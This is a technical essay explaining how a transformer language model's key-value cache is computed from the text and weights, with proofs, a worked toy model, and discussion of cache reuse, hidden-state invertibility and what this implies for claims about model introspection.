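# The key-value cache as a function of the text, and what that implies for a language model's access to its earlier states

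## How a language model stores and rereads its earlier computation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, a program picks one, and the network runs again on the longer text. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which processes each new piece using intermediate results from the pieces before it. The program saves those results in the key-value cache, which avoids a great deal of repeated computation.

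Engineers mostly discuss the cache as a matter of speed and memory. It also comes up in the debate over whether a model has any access to its own recent computation, because once the model has produced a word, only the word and the cache remain from that computation.

### Tokens, weights and the residual stream

All input reaches the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The software developer Ronacher (2025) points out in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* that the core model has no built-in way to distinguish a user's text from the assistant's replies. Special tokens mark whose turn it is, and providers insert other tokens that the user never sees, such as instructions and tool descriptions. The token prefix is all the tokens up to a given point, regardless of their source.

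How the network processes a token prefix depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, so a long conversation changes the network's input tokens but not its weights.

The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model with about four billion weights, each vector has 2,560 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 34 in this model, each with two parts. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward block works on each position separately. As the Hugging Face article *J-Space* explains, the network adds each block's update to that block's input and passes the sum to the next block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own, and after the last layer the network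 converts the final position's vector into a score for every token that might come next.

### Attention and the causal rule

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each layer, the network multiplies a position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query is usually explained as a description of what to look for, the key as a description of what a position contains, and the value as the content itself.

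The arithmetic is plainer than the gloss. For position $i$, the network takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each permitted position $j$, scales the results, and turns them into shares that add up to one. It then averages the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

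Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. A layer performs this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices (each copy is a "head"), joins the outputs, passes them through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Most current models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the sum depend on word order.

The most important part of the formula here is the condition $j\le i$. This is the causal rule, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that programmers enforce the rule with a mask that adds minus infinity (or a very large negative number) to the score of every later position, so that its share comes out as zero. The rule is needed because these models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it, and a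 model that could use later positions would copy the answer.

Under this rule, adding a sixth token changes nothing at the first five positions, so the program can keep their keys and values. The full argument is a short induction over the layers.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, as updated by the layers below it. At layer 20, a new position therefore attends to vectors that reflect 19 layers of processing, including information that attention in those layers brought in from earlier in the text.

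### One word, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token.

Generation starts with a phase called prefill. Because the whole prompt already exists, the hardware can compute all five tokens' positions in parallel at each layer, while the mask keeps later tokens out of earlier tokens' averages. At every layer, the program saves each position's keys and values. If we count what it saves for one position at one layer as one cache entry, Gemma 3-4B now has 170 entries (5 positions × 34 layers). The program discards the queries because no later position uses them.

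The model converts the final vector at the fifth position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which exponentiates and normalises scores as it does in attention, then turns them into probabilities. Suppose "stove" gets 0.50, "hob" gets 0.25, and thousands of other tokens share the rest.

The program then has to choose a token. The simplest policy, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Chat systems more often sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the most probable few. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of one half turns odds of two to one between "stove" and "hob" into four to one.

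Suppose the draw gives "stove", which becomes the sixth token of the text. The draw is the only deliberately random step in the procedure. The resulting text, "The kettle is on the stove", does not include the probabilities, such as the one-in-four chance of drawing "hob".

The cache still covers only five positions. "Stove" has no entries because the network has produced it as an output but has not yet taken it in as an input. That happens in the next step, which belongs to the second phase, decoding. The model looks up the vector for "stove" and sends it alone up through the layers. The first layer computes a query, a key and a value, adds the key and value to the store, compares the query with all six keys, averages the six values and adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward block then adds its own output. Each later layer does the same with its own six keys and values,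 and the model then outputs probabilities for the seventh token. The cache now has 204 entries.

The model repeats this step for each later token until it produces one that marks the end of the reply or the program reaches a length limit. At each step, the model reads the stored entries at every layer and adds one new entry per layer. Information therefore travels up through the layers at each position, and from earlier positions to later ones as keys and values.

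### What the cache saves, and what it costs

A program could do all this without a cache by discarding its computation after each token and running the whole text through the network again to get the next one. In a fairly ordinary exchange, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the network would then process 1,000 positions for the first new token, 1,001 for the second, and 1,499 for the last, or 624,750 in total. With a cache, it processes the prompt once and then one position for each further token, or 1,499 in total. That is more than 400 times fewer, and the ratio grows with the length of the reply.

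Even with the cache, the model must compare each new query with every stored key, so a step late in a long text takes more computation than an early one. As a result, according to Xiao and Zhu, prefill is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic, while decoding is limited by the time it takes to fetch the cache from memory.

The store is also large. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work out the figure for Gemma 3-4B. Each token needs a key and a value (2), at each of 34 layers, for each of 4 key-value heads, with 256 numbers apiece, at 2 bytes per number:

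$$2\times 34\times 4\times 256\times 2 = 139{,}264\ \text{bytes}\approx 136\ \text{KB}$$

In one test, the cache grew to 103 MB over twenty turns of conversation. A token takes up 136 KB when the cache holds all its entries. In 29 of the model's 34 layers, attention covers only a limited window of recent tokens, so a program can drop older entries from those layers.

For comparison, the word "stove" takes five bytes to write down. The cache devotes well over twenty thousand times as much space to it.

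A large cache slows text generation. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) measured the maximum number of tokens per second that a single H100 graphics processor could produce with an eight-billion-weight Llama model. This rate fell 77-fold as the text in front of the model grew from about 1,000 tokens to 120,000. Much of the engineering around the cache is meant to shrink it or keep less of it.

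Providers also have to decide how long to keep the cache. With the most common kind of interface, as Ronacher describes, the user's software sends the entire conversation again at every turn. If the server still has the cache for that conversation, it continues from there. If it has cleared the cache to make room for other customers, it runs prefill over the whole transcript, including the model's own earlier replies. The user notices a delay at most. So when a model writes its fifth reply, the keys and values it draws on may date from the first four turns, or the server may have just recomputed them.

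### Two remarks about the same store

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the term self-reports for statements a model makes about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. Suppose that, just after the sentence about the kettle, someone asks the model whether it nearly wrote a different last word, and it replies that it nearly wrote "hob". That reply is a self-report, and in this example it is correct.

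But we can't conclude much from the reply being correct, because anyone who knows British kitchens could have made the same guess from the sentence alone. The reply is interesting because it may have come from self-access, which is a model's use of its own internal states, past or present, to answer a question about them. An introspective report is a true self-report produced through self-access.

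Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must run inside the network and not through the words the model has already produced, which rules out a model that infers its state by rereading its replies. Finally, the model must internally represent that it is in the state before describing it, so that the state does not produce the description directly. Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated this last condition directly.

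*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirements of accuracy and causal connection and adds that the information must be unavailable to third parties who lack special access to the model. This requires privileged access, an advantage the model has over outside observers. A report could meet Lindsey's first three conditions and still fail this requirement.

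The cache doesn't appear in most of these definitions. But in conversation, people usually end up arguing about it, and they tend to make one of two remarks.

One claim is that a model remembers what it was thinking a moment ago. Its earlier computation produces a very large number of stored keys and values, which it reads when processing later tokens. Lindsey writes that experiments on Anthropic's Claude models show "some ability to recall prior internal representations". In one experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a short document, based on a post by a writer known as Janus, which argues that the cache makes activations from earlier positions directly available to later computation, and that it is therefore wrong to call introspection on past states impossible in principle. Ronacher, writing from a software engineering perspective, makes the stronger claim that sending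 the tokens again brings back the content of the text but "won't restore the exact derived state the model had built".

The other remark is that a model cannot remember anything of the kind, because the cache is only a speed-up. Qasim and colleagues make the technical part of this claim when they write that the cache "provides a speed advantage but carries no additional information". People who make the remark often go much further. They say that a program could delete the cache after every word and the model would write the same thing, so at each word the model is in effect processing the text for the first time, and anything it writes about its earlier thoughts is guesswork from the transcript.

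The two camps contradict each other on whether running the same tokens through the same weights reproduces the earlier states, which is a question about arithmetic. The larger disagreement is about what would follow for the model that nearly wrote "hob" if the text and the weights together determine every number in the cache. In what sense could a model then have access to its own earlier states, and what could it tell us about them that we couldn't work out without asking it?

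## Why the text and the weights fix the cache

We can settle mathematically whether the same tokens and weights always give the same stored states. The short proof needs only the formulas for a single layer, written out a little more fully than before.

Let $x_i$ be the token at position $i$, and let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at that position after $\ell$ layers. At the bottom, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the vector that the network looks up for $x_i$. Layer $\ell$ takes the vector from the layer below, rescales it to a standard size (the function $n$) and multiplies it by its own weight matrices:

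$$q_i^{(\ell)}=R_i W_Q^{(\ell)} n(h_i^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad k_i^{(\ell)}=R_i W_K^{(\ell)} n(h_i^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad v_i^{(\ell)}=W_V^{(\ell)} n(h_i^{(\ell-1)})$$

$R_i$ is the rotation that encodes position, and within a layer it depends only on $i$. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to $h_i^{(0)}$, which doesn't change the argument.

With the attention shares $\alpha$ as before, and $F$ for the feed-forward block, the layer then updates the residual stream in two steps:

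$$o_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)}v_j^{(\ell)},\qquad \tilde h_i^{(\ell)}=h_i^{(\ell-1)}+W_O^{(\ell)}o_i^{(\ell)},\qquad h_i^{(\ell)}=\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}+F^{(\ell)}\big(n(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Of all these quantities, the program keeps only $k_i^{(\ell)}$ and $v_i^{(\ell)}$.

### The induction

The claim is that for every layer $\ell$ and every position $p$, the vector $h_p^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_p$ and the weights.

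The claim holds before the first layer because $h_p^{(0)}$ comes from a table and depends only on $x_p$ (and on $p$, in a model like GPT-2). Now suppose it holds at every position after $\ell-1$ layers. In layer $\ell$, the query, key and value at position $p$ are computed from $h_p^{(\ell-1)}$, so they depend only on the first $p$ tokens. The key and value at an earlier position $j$ depend only on the first $j$ tokens, which are among the first $p$. The causal rule excludes every later position, so the attention shares and the average $o_p^{(\ell)}$ also depend only on the first $p$ tokens. Everything else in the layer works on position $p$ by itself. The claim therefore holds after $\ell$ layers and, by induction, after every layer.

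The cache entry for position $p$ at layer $\ell$ comes from $h_p^{(\ell-1)}$, so the claim covers it too. In the notation of information theory, where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about one thing once we know another, and $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$H\big(k_p^{(\ell)},v_p^{(\ell)}\,\big|\,x_1,\dots,x_p,\theta\big)=0$$

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves the same thing with matrices and calls it causal prefix invariance. Appending a token adds one row to the bottom of each matrix. It also adds a column of minus infinities to the attention scores of the old rows, which the softmax turns into zeros, so the old rows of the output don't change. Pakniyat also proves that the cache and the next token are enough to compute the next cache and the next set of scores. A program can therefore continue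 the text from either the cache or the earlier tokens, without needing both.

The proof holds for many variations in model design. If a layer attends only to the last thousand tokens, for example, the sum runs over fewer positions, but they are still among the first $p$. The proof does require the causal rule, fixed weights, exact arithmetic and a run in which nobody alters a vector or a cache entry.

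### A model small enough to work by hand

A toy model with two layers shows the dependence. Each position's residual stream holds a single number, $h$, instead of a vector. Attention weights all permitted positions equally, so it needs no queries or keys, and we leave out the feed-forward block. The cached value is half of $h$, $v=0.5h$, and each layer adds the average of the values at the permitted positions to $h$, $h'=h+\text{mean}(v)$.

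Suppose the text is A, B, and the starting numbers are 1 for A and 3 for B. The first layer caches half of each number, 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Position A attends only to its own cached value, so its number becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Position B attends to both cached values, which average 1, so its number becomes 3 + 1 = 4. The second layer caches half of each result, 0.75 for A and 2 for B.

Now append a third token, C = 5:

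| | A = 1 | B = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value, first layer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of visible values | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Residual stream after the first layer | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Cached value, second layer | 0.75 | 2 | 3.25 |

Adding C does not change the columns for A and B. If a program deletes those four cached values and runs 1 and 3 through the model again, it gets 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 2 back.

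The causal rule keeps existing cache entries from changing as the text grows. Without it, A would average over the whole text, and its second-layer value would be 1 with two tokens and 1.25 with three. Every new token would make the whole cache out of date.

Earlier tokens are another matter. Replace A = 1 by A = 5 and leave B alone. B's first-layer value is still 1.5, because it depends on B only. But the average at B is now (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2, its number after the first layer is 5, and its second-layer value moves from 2 to 2.5. So B's entry carries a trace of A. In general, B's second-layer value is

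$$\tfrac{1}{8}A+\tfrac{5}{8}B$$

In a real model the mixture is far more complicated and builds up over dozens of layers. The upper layers' cache entries for the last token of a long document can contain information from thousands of earlier tokens.

### Sampled, typed and pasted tokens

Sampling doesn't undermine the argument, because the random draw affects later computation only through the token it selects. In the sentence about the kettle, for example, chance selected "stove" rather than "hob", and only that token was passed on. In Pakniyat's formula for a step of generation, the new text is the old text with one token added (shortened if it exceeds the model's limit), and the random draw appears only in the choice of that token.

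The network looks up the vector for "stove" in the same table whether the model sampled the word or a person typed it. A high-temperature draw that lands on "stove" leaves the same cache entries as greedy decoding. Running the network on "The kettle is on the" again also recovers the 0.25 probability of the runner-up, "hob". Only the random number the program used and the temperature setting are lost.

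If a model writes a paragraph and a developer inserts the same paragraph at the same place in a fresh conversation, the two caches are identical in exact arithmetic. The model might still guess from the style that it wrote the paragraph, but no cache entry records who wrote it.

The tokens must match, which requires more than the same wording. If a user pastes a model's reply into their own message, the prefix changes because the markers around the text now indicate the user's turn. A model can also generate a word as two tokens when the software would encode the same word as one if someone typed it. Some interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's reply, which can reproduce the original prefix exactly. A server that rebuilds a cleared cache from the stored tokens also reproduces it exactly.

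In exact arithmetic, sending the same tokens again therefore restores the exact derived state, contrary to Ronacher's claim. But a user who resends only the visible conversation may be leaving out instructions that the provider inserted, and the state will then differ because the text is different.

Pakniyat also shows that a model using greedy decoding must eventually enter a permanent loop if it never stops writing, reads only a window of the most recent tokens, and computes its states afresh from that window. This happens because there are finitely many possible windows, and each one always leads to the same next token. The model has no memory outside the text that could break the loop.

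### Reusing the cache of a shared beginning

Because the text and the weights fix the cache, providers of language models save money by reusing it across requests, a technique called prefix caching. If a thousand requests begin with the same long document, the server can run prefill on the document once and use the stored entries for all of them, whatever question follows.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, proposes extending the practice across companies, so that a publisher would compute the cache of a popular document and others pay to use it. Zhang tested the idea on a laptop chip with Qwen3-4B, a model of about four billion weights. Continuing from a loaded cache gave the same 24 greedy tokens as processing the document from scratch. Processing 3,774 tokens took 14.71 seconds, while one step that read the finished cache took 0.296 seconds, so reuse was about 50 times faster.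 For a 255-token text, it was 8.6 times faster.

Zhang grants that such a cache contains no information beyond the document. The buyer already has the text, or could get it, and pays to skip the computation. The cache for those 3,774 tokens takes up 557 MB. Zhang estimates that sending it over a network costs about 4.9 cents, while the computation it saves costs about 1.9 cents, so the scheme saves money only if the cache stays in the provider's data centre.

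Cache entries can be reused exactly only for a beginning that the texts share. If a program processes B = 3 on its own in the toy model, the average at B is 1.5, its number becomes 4.5, and the second layer caches 2.25. When B follows A = 1, the correct cached value is 2. If a program computes caches for two passages separately and joins them, the second passage's entries don't reflect the first passage at all.

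### Running models with and without the cache

Qasim and colleagues tested the equivalence on six models from four families, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Each model generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding twice, once using the cache normally and once reprocessing the entire text at every step without a cache. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

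The test covered only 180 tokens in total, using a single prompt that asked for a simple explanation of why the sky is blue. Comparing greedy tokens is also a coarse check, because a slight change in the scores alters the output only where two candidates are nearly tied. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) found that, on longer answers to maths problems, rounding made cached and uncached runs diverge every time in 16-bit arithmetic but never changed a token in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof is the main reason to believe the equivalence. The experiment mostly confirms that ordinary software follows the formulas closely enough for a short answer to come out the same.

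In another experiment, Qasim and colleagues gave a 135-million-weight model two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other asking what language people speak in France. Partway through the second run, they replaced the residual stream with the one from the same layer of the first run. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the undisturbed first run, and the result was the same at each of the 30 layers. They infer that the residual stream is the complete state of the computation at each depth. That is correct for the next token, but the formulas already guarantee it, because after the swap the upper layers use only numbers from the first prompt.

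### What it takes to rebuild an entry

Qasim and colleagues write that keys and values are projections of the residual stream and that recomputing them from "a single residual vector per token" gives zero error. This wording combines two different operations, so it needs more care than the result does.

One check is to rebuild a layer's keys and values from the vector that entered that layer. They recorded these vectors during a run, applied the normalisation, the weight matrix and the rotation, and compared the results with the cache. The difference was exactly zero in every layer with full attention. But the program made the cache entries in the same way, so the result holds almost by definition, and it would hold even if the residual stream contained something the text did not imply.

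The other operation rebuilds a token's keys and values at every layer from one stored vector. Qasim and colleagues propose this to save memory, in a scheme called KV-Direct, and write that a "single residual vector serves *all L* layers". For Gemma 3-4B, that vector takes 5 KB, while the token's full set of keys and values takes 136 KB.

Each token has 34 residual vectors in this model, one entering each layer. A program can't compute the keys of layer 20 by projecting the vector that enters the first layer. It has to run the first 19 layers, and it has to run them for the whole text because attention in each one draws on all the permitted earlier positions.

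Three of the same researchers took this up eight months later in *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *AnchorKV* treats the single vector as one end of a range of options. At that end, rebuilding the whole cache means running every layer but the last over the entire prefix, or 23 layers of a 24-layer model, if the program rebuilds the entries in order on the way up. When the researchers skipped the rerun and projected keys and values from another layer's vector, they got errors in all 34 cases where the test applied. When they did the rerun with the arithmetic in the same order as the first time, the rebuilt caches matched the originals bit for bit in models from six families.

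At the other end of the range, a program stores every layer's vector and needs only the projection, which takes little compute. For Gemma 3-4B, the vectors take up 34 × 5 KB = 170 KB per token, which is more than the cache they would replace. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take up twice as much space as the cache.

So the small memory figure and the fast reconstruction belong to different schemes. Qasim and colleagues report that rebuilding entries can take as little as 17% of the time it takes to read them from memory, but this timing covers only the projection. Li and colleagues timed the full rerun. With about 32,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.3 seconds to produce its next token from single stored vectors, compared with 0.13 seconds when the cache was still in memory.

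When KV-Direct stores a single vector per token, it in effect keeps the text and runs the model on it again. Each layer is computed from the one below, so a single vector can supply every layer's keys and values only if it is the one at the bottom. In a model that encodes position by rotation, that vector is just the token's row in the lookup table. It takes 5 KB to store, while the token's number would fit in three bytes.

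Qasim and colleagues report one exception to exact reconstruction. In Gemma's 29 sliding-window layers, where attention covers only recent tokens, they rebuilt the values correctly but not the keys. With their layer-by-layer method, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level of random guessing. They concluded that keys in these layers need position information that the residual vector does not supply.

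The cache can still be computed from the text in these layers, as it can in the others. The failure was in the shortcut from a stored vector to a key. When Li and colleagues supplied the token's position, which takes four bytes, and the rotation setting for Gemma's sliding-window layers, which differs from the setting in the other layers, they rebuilt those layers' keys exactly. The position is the token's place in the text, and the rotation setting is part of the model's fixed design. Gemma also passed the original 30-token test, in which the program reran the whole text with the sliding windows in place.

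### From the states back to the text

The text fixes the cache. Does the cache also fix the text, or could two different texts leave the same states?

Recovering the text from a complete cache is fairly easy. A first-layer entry depends only on the token and its position, so someone with the weights can compute the entry for every token in the vocabulary and use the results as a codebook. In the toy model, 0.5 can only have come from 1, and 1.5 only from 3.

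Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the harder result that the last position's vector at the top of the network almost surely identifies the whole prompt by itself. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

The toy model helps to explain the "almost surely". After the first layer, the text 1, 3 gives its last position the number 4. The text 6, 2 does as well, because the cached values are 3 and 1, their average is 2, and 2 + 2 = 4. So these two texts collide. But now let the weight in $v=wh$ vary. The texts give

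$$3+2w\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2+4w$$

and these are equal only when $w$ is exactly 0.5. We chose 0.5 because it made the sums easy. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of hitting it.

The general proof follows the same idea. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a function of all the weights. If every part of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through. If they differ only at earlier positions, an attention head can attend almost entirely to a position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the exceptional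 weights for all pairs together still have volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training does not make two prompts' final vectors equal either.

The assumptions are that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of ordinary steps, and that the components are smooth. Setting the weights by hand can break the result, for example by giving two words the same vector in the lookup table. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and lists common practices that the theorem does not cover, including clipping large updates and training in low precision.

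Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and collections of computer code, compared the final vectors in about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B this made more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The searches covered a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but the second concentrated on those where collisions seemed most likely.

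On a real computer, the theorem cannot hold for the last vector at every text length, because the vector has a fixed number of bits. In Gemma 3-4B it has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 262,000 takes 18 bits, so from 2,276 tokens onwards there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share one. Nobody is likely to come across such a pair by accident. This limit does not apply to the complete cache, because the cache grows with the text.

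Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with the internal vectors rounded to 8 bits per number, but a few appeared at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The vectors of the closest prompts also got closer together as texts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the vectors, which gives a slightly different model whose vectors still take finely spaced values.

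Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers text in practice from the weights and the vectors of all positions at one layer. It works from left to right. At each position it already has the earlier tokens, so it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed vector. Suppose we see only the toy model's second-layer values, 0.75 and 2. The first value is three quarters of the first token, so A = 1. The formula for B's value then gives B = 3. The rival text 6, 2 would also have a second value of 2, but its first value would be 4.5.

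A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so SIPIT uses gradients (calculations of which way to adjust a guess) to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. It still works with noisy vectors if the error in each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

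A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), shows how the search can fail even when the hidden states contain enough information to recover the text. It also used GPT-2 Small, with the top-layer vectors from every position in ten-token snippets of web text. Its method adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's state matches the observed one, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of the snippets exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 snippets in a set tested with both methods, and was 47 times faster than the more thorough version.

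Most of the errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie so close together that a small error in the search leads to a neighbouring token. The method recovered names and technical terms more accurately. Even when it chose the wrong token, the correct one was usually near the top of the candidate list. An attacker can detect a wrong choice without having the original text, because the model then fails to reproduce the observed vectors. These results come from one small model and very short texts.

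Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the converse result from internal vectors to the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies. Under the same assumptions, two different hidden instructions almost surely lead to different probabilities, so with unlimited data and computing power one could identify an instruction from the replies. They tried this with number sequences from a model instructed to love a particular animal. Their search produced instructions that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but the wording only approximated the original. Seven of the eight other search methods they tried never produced an instruction that named the animal.

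## What a later token can read and what it would have to work out again

The proof covers every number that the network computes, including the many that the program discards straight after use. A later token can read only the ones that the program keeps. In "The kettle is on the", the model assigned its probabilities to "stove" and "hob" at the last "the". This is what remains from that position:

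| Computed at the last "the" | In the cache afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Key and value at each layer | Yes |
| Residual vector entering each layer | Only as projected into that layer's key and value |
| Query at each layer | No |
| Attention shares, such as the weight on "kettle" | No, though the resulting average affects the entries of higher layers |
| Hidden units of each feed-forward block | No, though the block's output affects the entries of higher layers |
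| Output of the last layer | No |
| Probabilities of "stove", "hob" and all other tokens | No |

The key and value preserve only part of the residual vector they come from. In Gemma 3-4B, the vector has 2,560 numbers, while the key and value have 1,024 each, or 2,048 together, so algebra alone can't recover the vector from one layer's key and value.

More information is lost inside the feed-forward blocks. Each block expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the hidden units, applies a simple function to them and compresses the result to the original length. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1,600 numbers per vector and 4,800 hidden units per block. Only the compressed result joins the residual stream, so later positions cannot read anything the compression drops.

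The output of the last layer doesn't reach the cache either. In a 34-layer model, the highest cache entries are computed from the vector after layer 33, and what layer 34 adds is used only to score the next token. The program therefore keeps no record that "hob" had a probability of 0.25. The vector after layer 33 may already nearly determine those scores, in which case the top entries contain a good deal of information about the leading candidates. But a later position reads those entries only in layer 34, at the end of its own pass.

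### Late results leave few layers to use them

At each layer, a position reads only the entries that earlier positions stored at that same layer, which come from the output of the layer below. A result that first appears in the residual stream after layer $m$ is therefore readable from layer $m+1$ upwards, which leaves $L-m$ of the model's $L$ layers to do something with it. For a model with 34 layers:

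| Result appears after layer | First readable in layer | Layers left to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 24 |
| 20 | 21 | 14 |
| 30 | 31 | 4 |
| 33 | 34 | 1 |
| 34 | never | 0 |

Only five of Gemma's layers attend to the whole text, and the rest use sliding windows. Distant positions therefore can't directly read a result that forms above the last of the five full-attention layers.

In the toy model, with the text A = 1, B = 3, position B has the number 4 after the first layer. The second layer adds the average of 0.75 and 2, which gives 5.375. The program would use this number to choose the next token and then discard it. When C is added, it reads the cached values 0.75 and 2 in its second layer. These are enough to work out 5.375, by doubling the 2 to get 4 and then adding the average of the two values. But C is already in its last layer, which can only average all three cached values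 and add the result to C's own number, giving 6.5 + 2 = 8.5. C would need at least one more layer, with suitable weights, to compute 5.375.

A result moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one position to another through the cache. If one position reads it in layer 31 and adds it to its residual stream, other positions can read it there only from layer 32. A chain of computation that runs through the cache alone therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is.

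Information computed in later layers can return to the first layer only through an output token. When the model outputs "stove", the word enters the next step at the first layer, and every layer can process it. But a token holds far fewer bits than a residual vector.

### The same information, with the work already done

The cache has zero conditional entropy given the text and the weights, but entropy measures the uncertainty that remains for a reader with unlimited computing power.

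The program that runs the model can stop, send the whole text through the weights again and rebuild every cache entry. The next token's position can't do this because it has only one vector, which goes through each layer once. Gemma has 34 layers, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the earlier positions have gone through 34,000 layer-steps in total, and the new position adds 34. If the cache held only the first layer's entries, which amount to the bare tokens, the new position would have to extract everything it needed from those tokens within its own 34 layers, and it could not repeat the earlier positions' work there.

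If a program deletes the cache after every word, it recomputes the entries for earlier positions before the new position needs them. The new position still reads finished entries from 1,000 other positions, so it is wrong to describe the model as reading the text for the first time at each word.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the average penalty under the best of those rules, and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

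$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the correct answer $y$ after seeing $x$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the measure reduces to ordinary Shannon information. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could break the code, but it contains almost no usable information for a human reader until it is decrypted.

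In a smaller example, let $a$ and $b$ be the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the reader can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and turn the sum into a probability. Given $a$ and $b$, its uncertainty about $Y$ stays at one bit, because no weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the differing ones. If we also store a third number $c$, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match, the reader's uncertainty falls to zero, even though the tosses determine $c$ completely and its conditional entropy given them is zero.

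The stored number plays the part of a cache entry. To say how much an entry adds for someone who already has the text, we need the conditional form of the measure, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information in $Z$ about $Y$ that is usable beyond a variable $W$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid W)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid W)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid W,Z)$$

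With the text as $W$ and the cache as $Z$, the Shannon version of this quantity is always zero for a model with known weights. The usable version can be large if $\mathcal V$ contains only functions that a few remaining layers can compute. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that a program computes from data, which create no information but can make existing information more usable.

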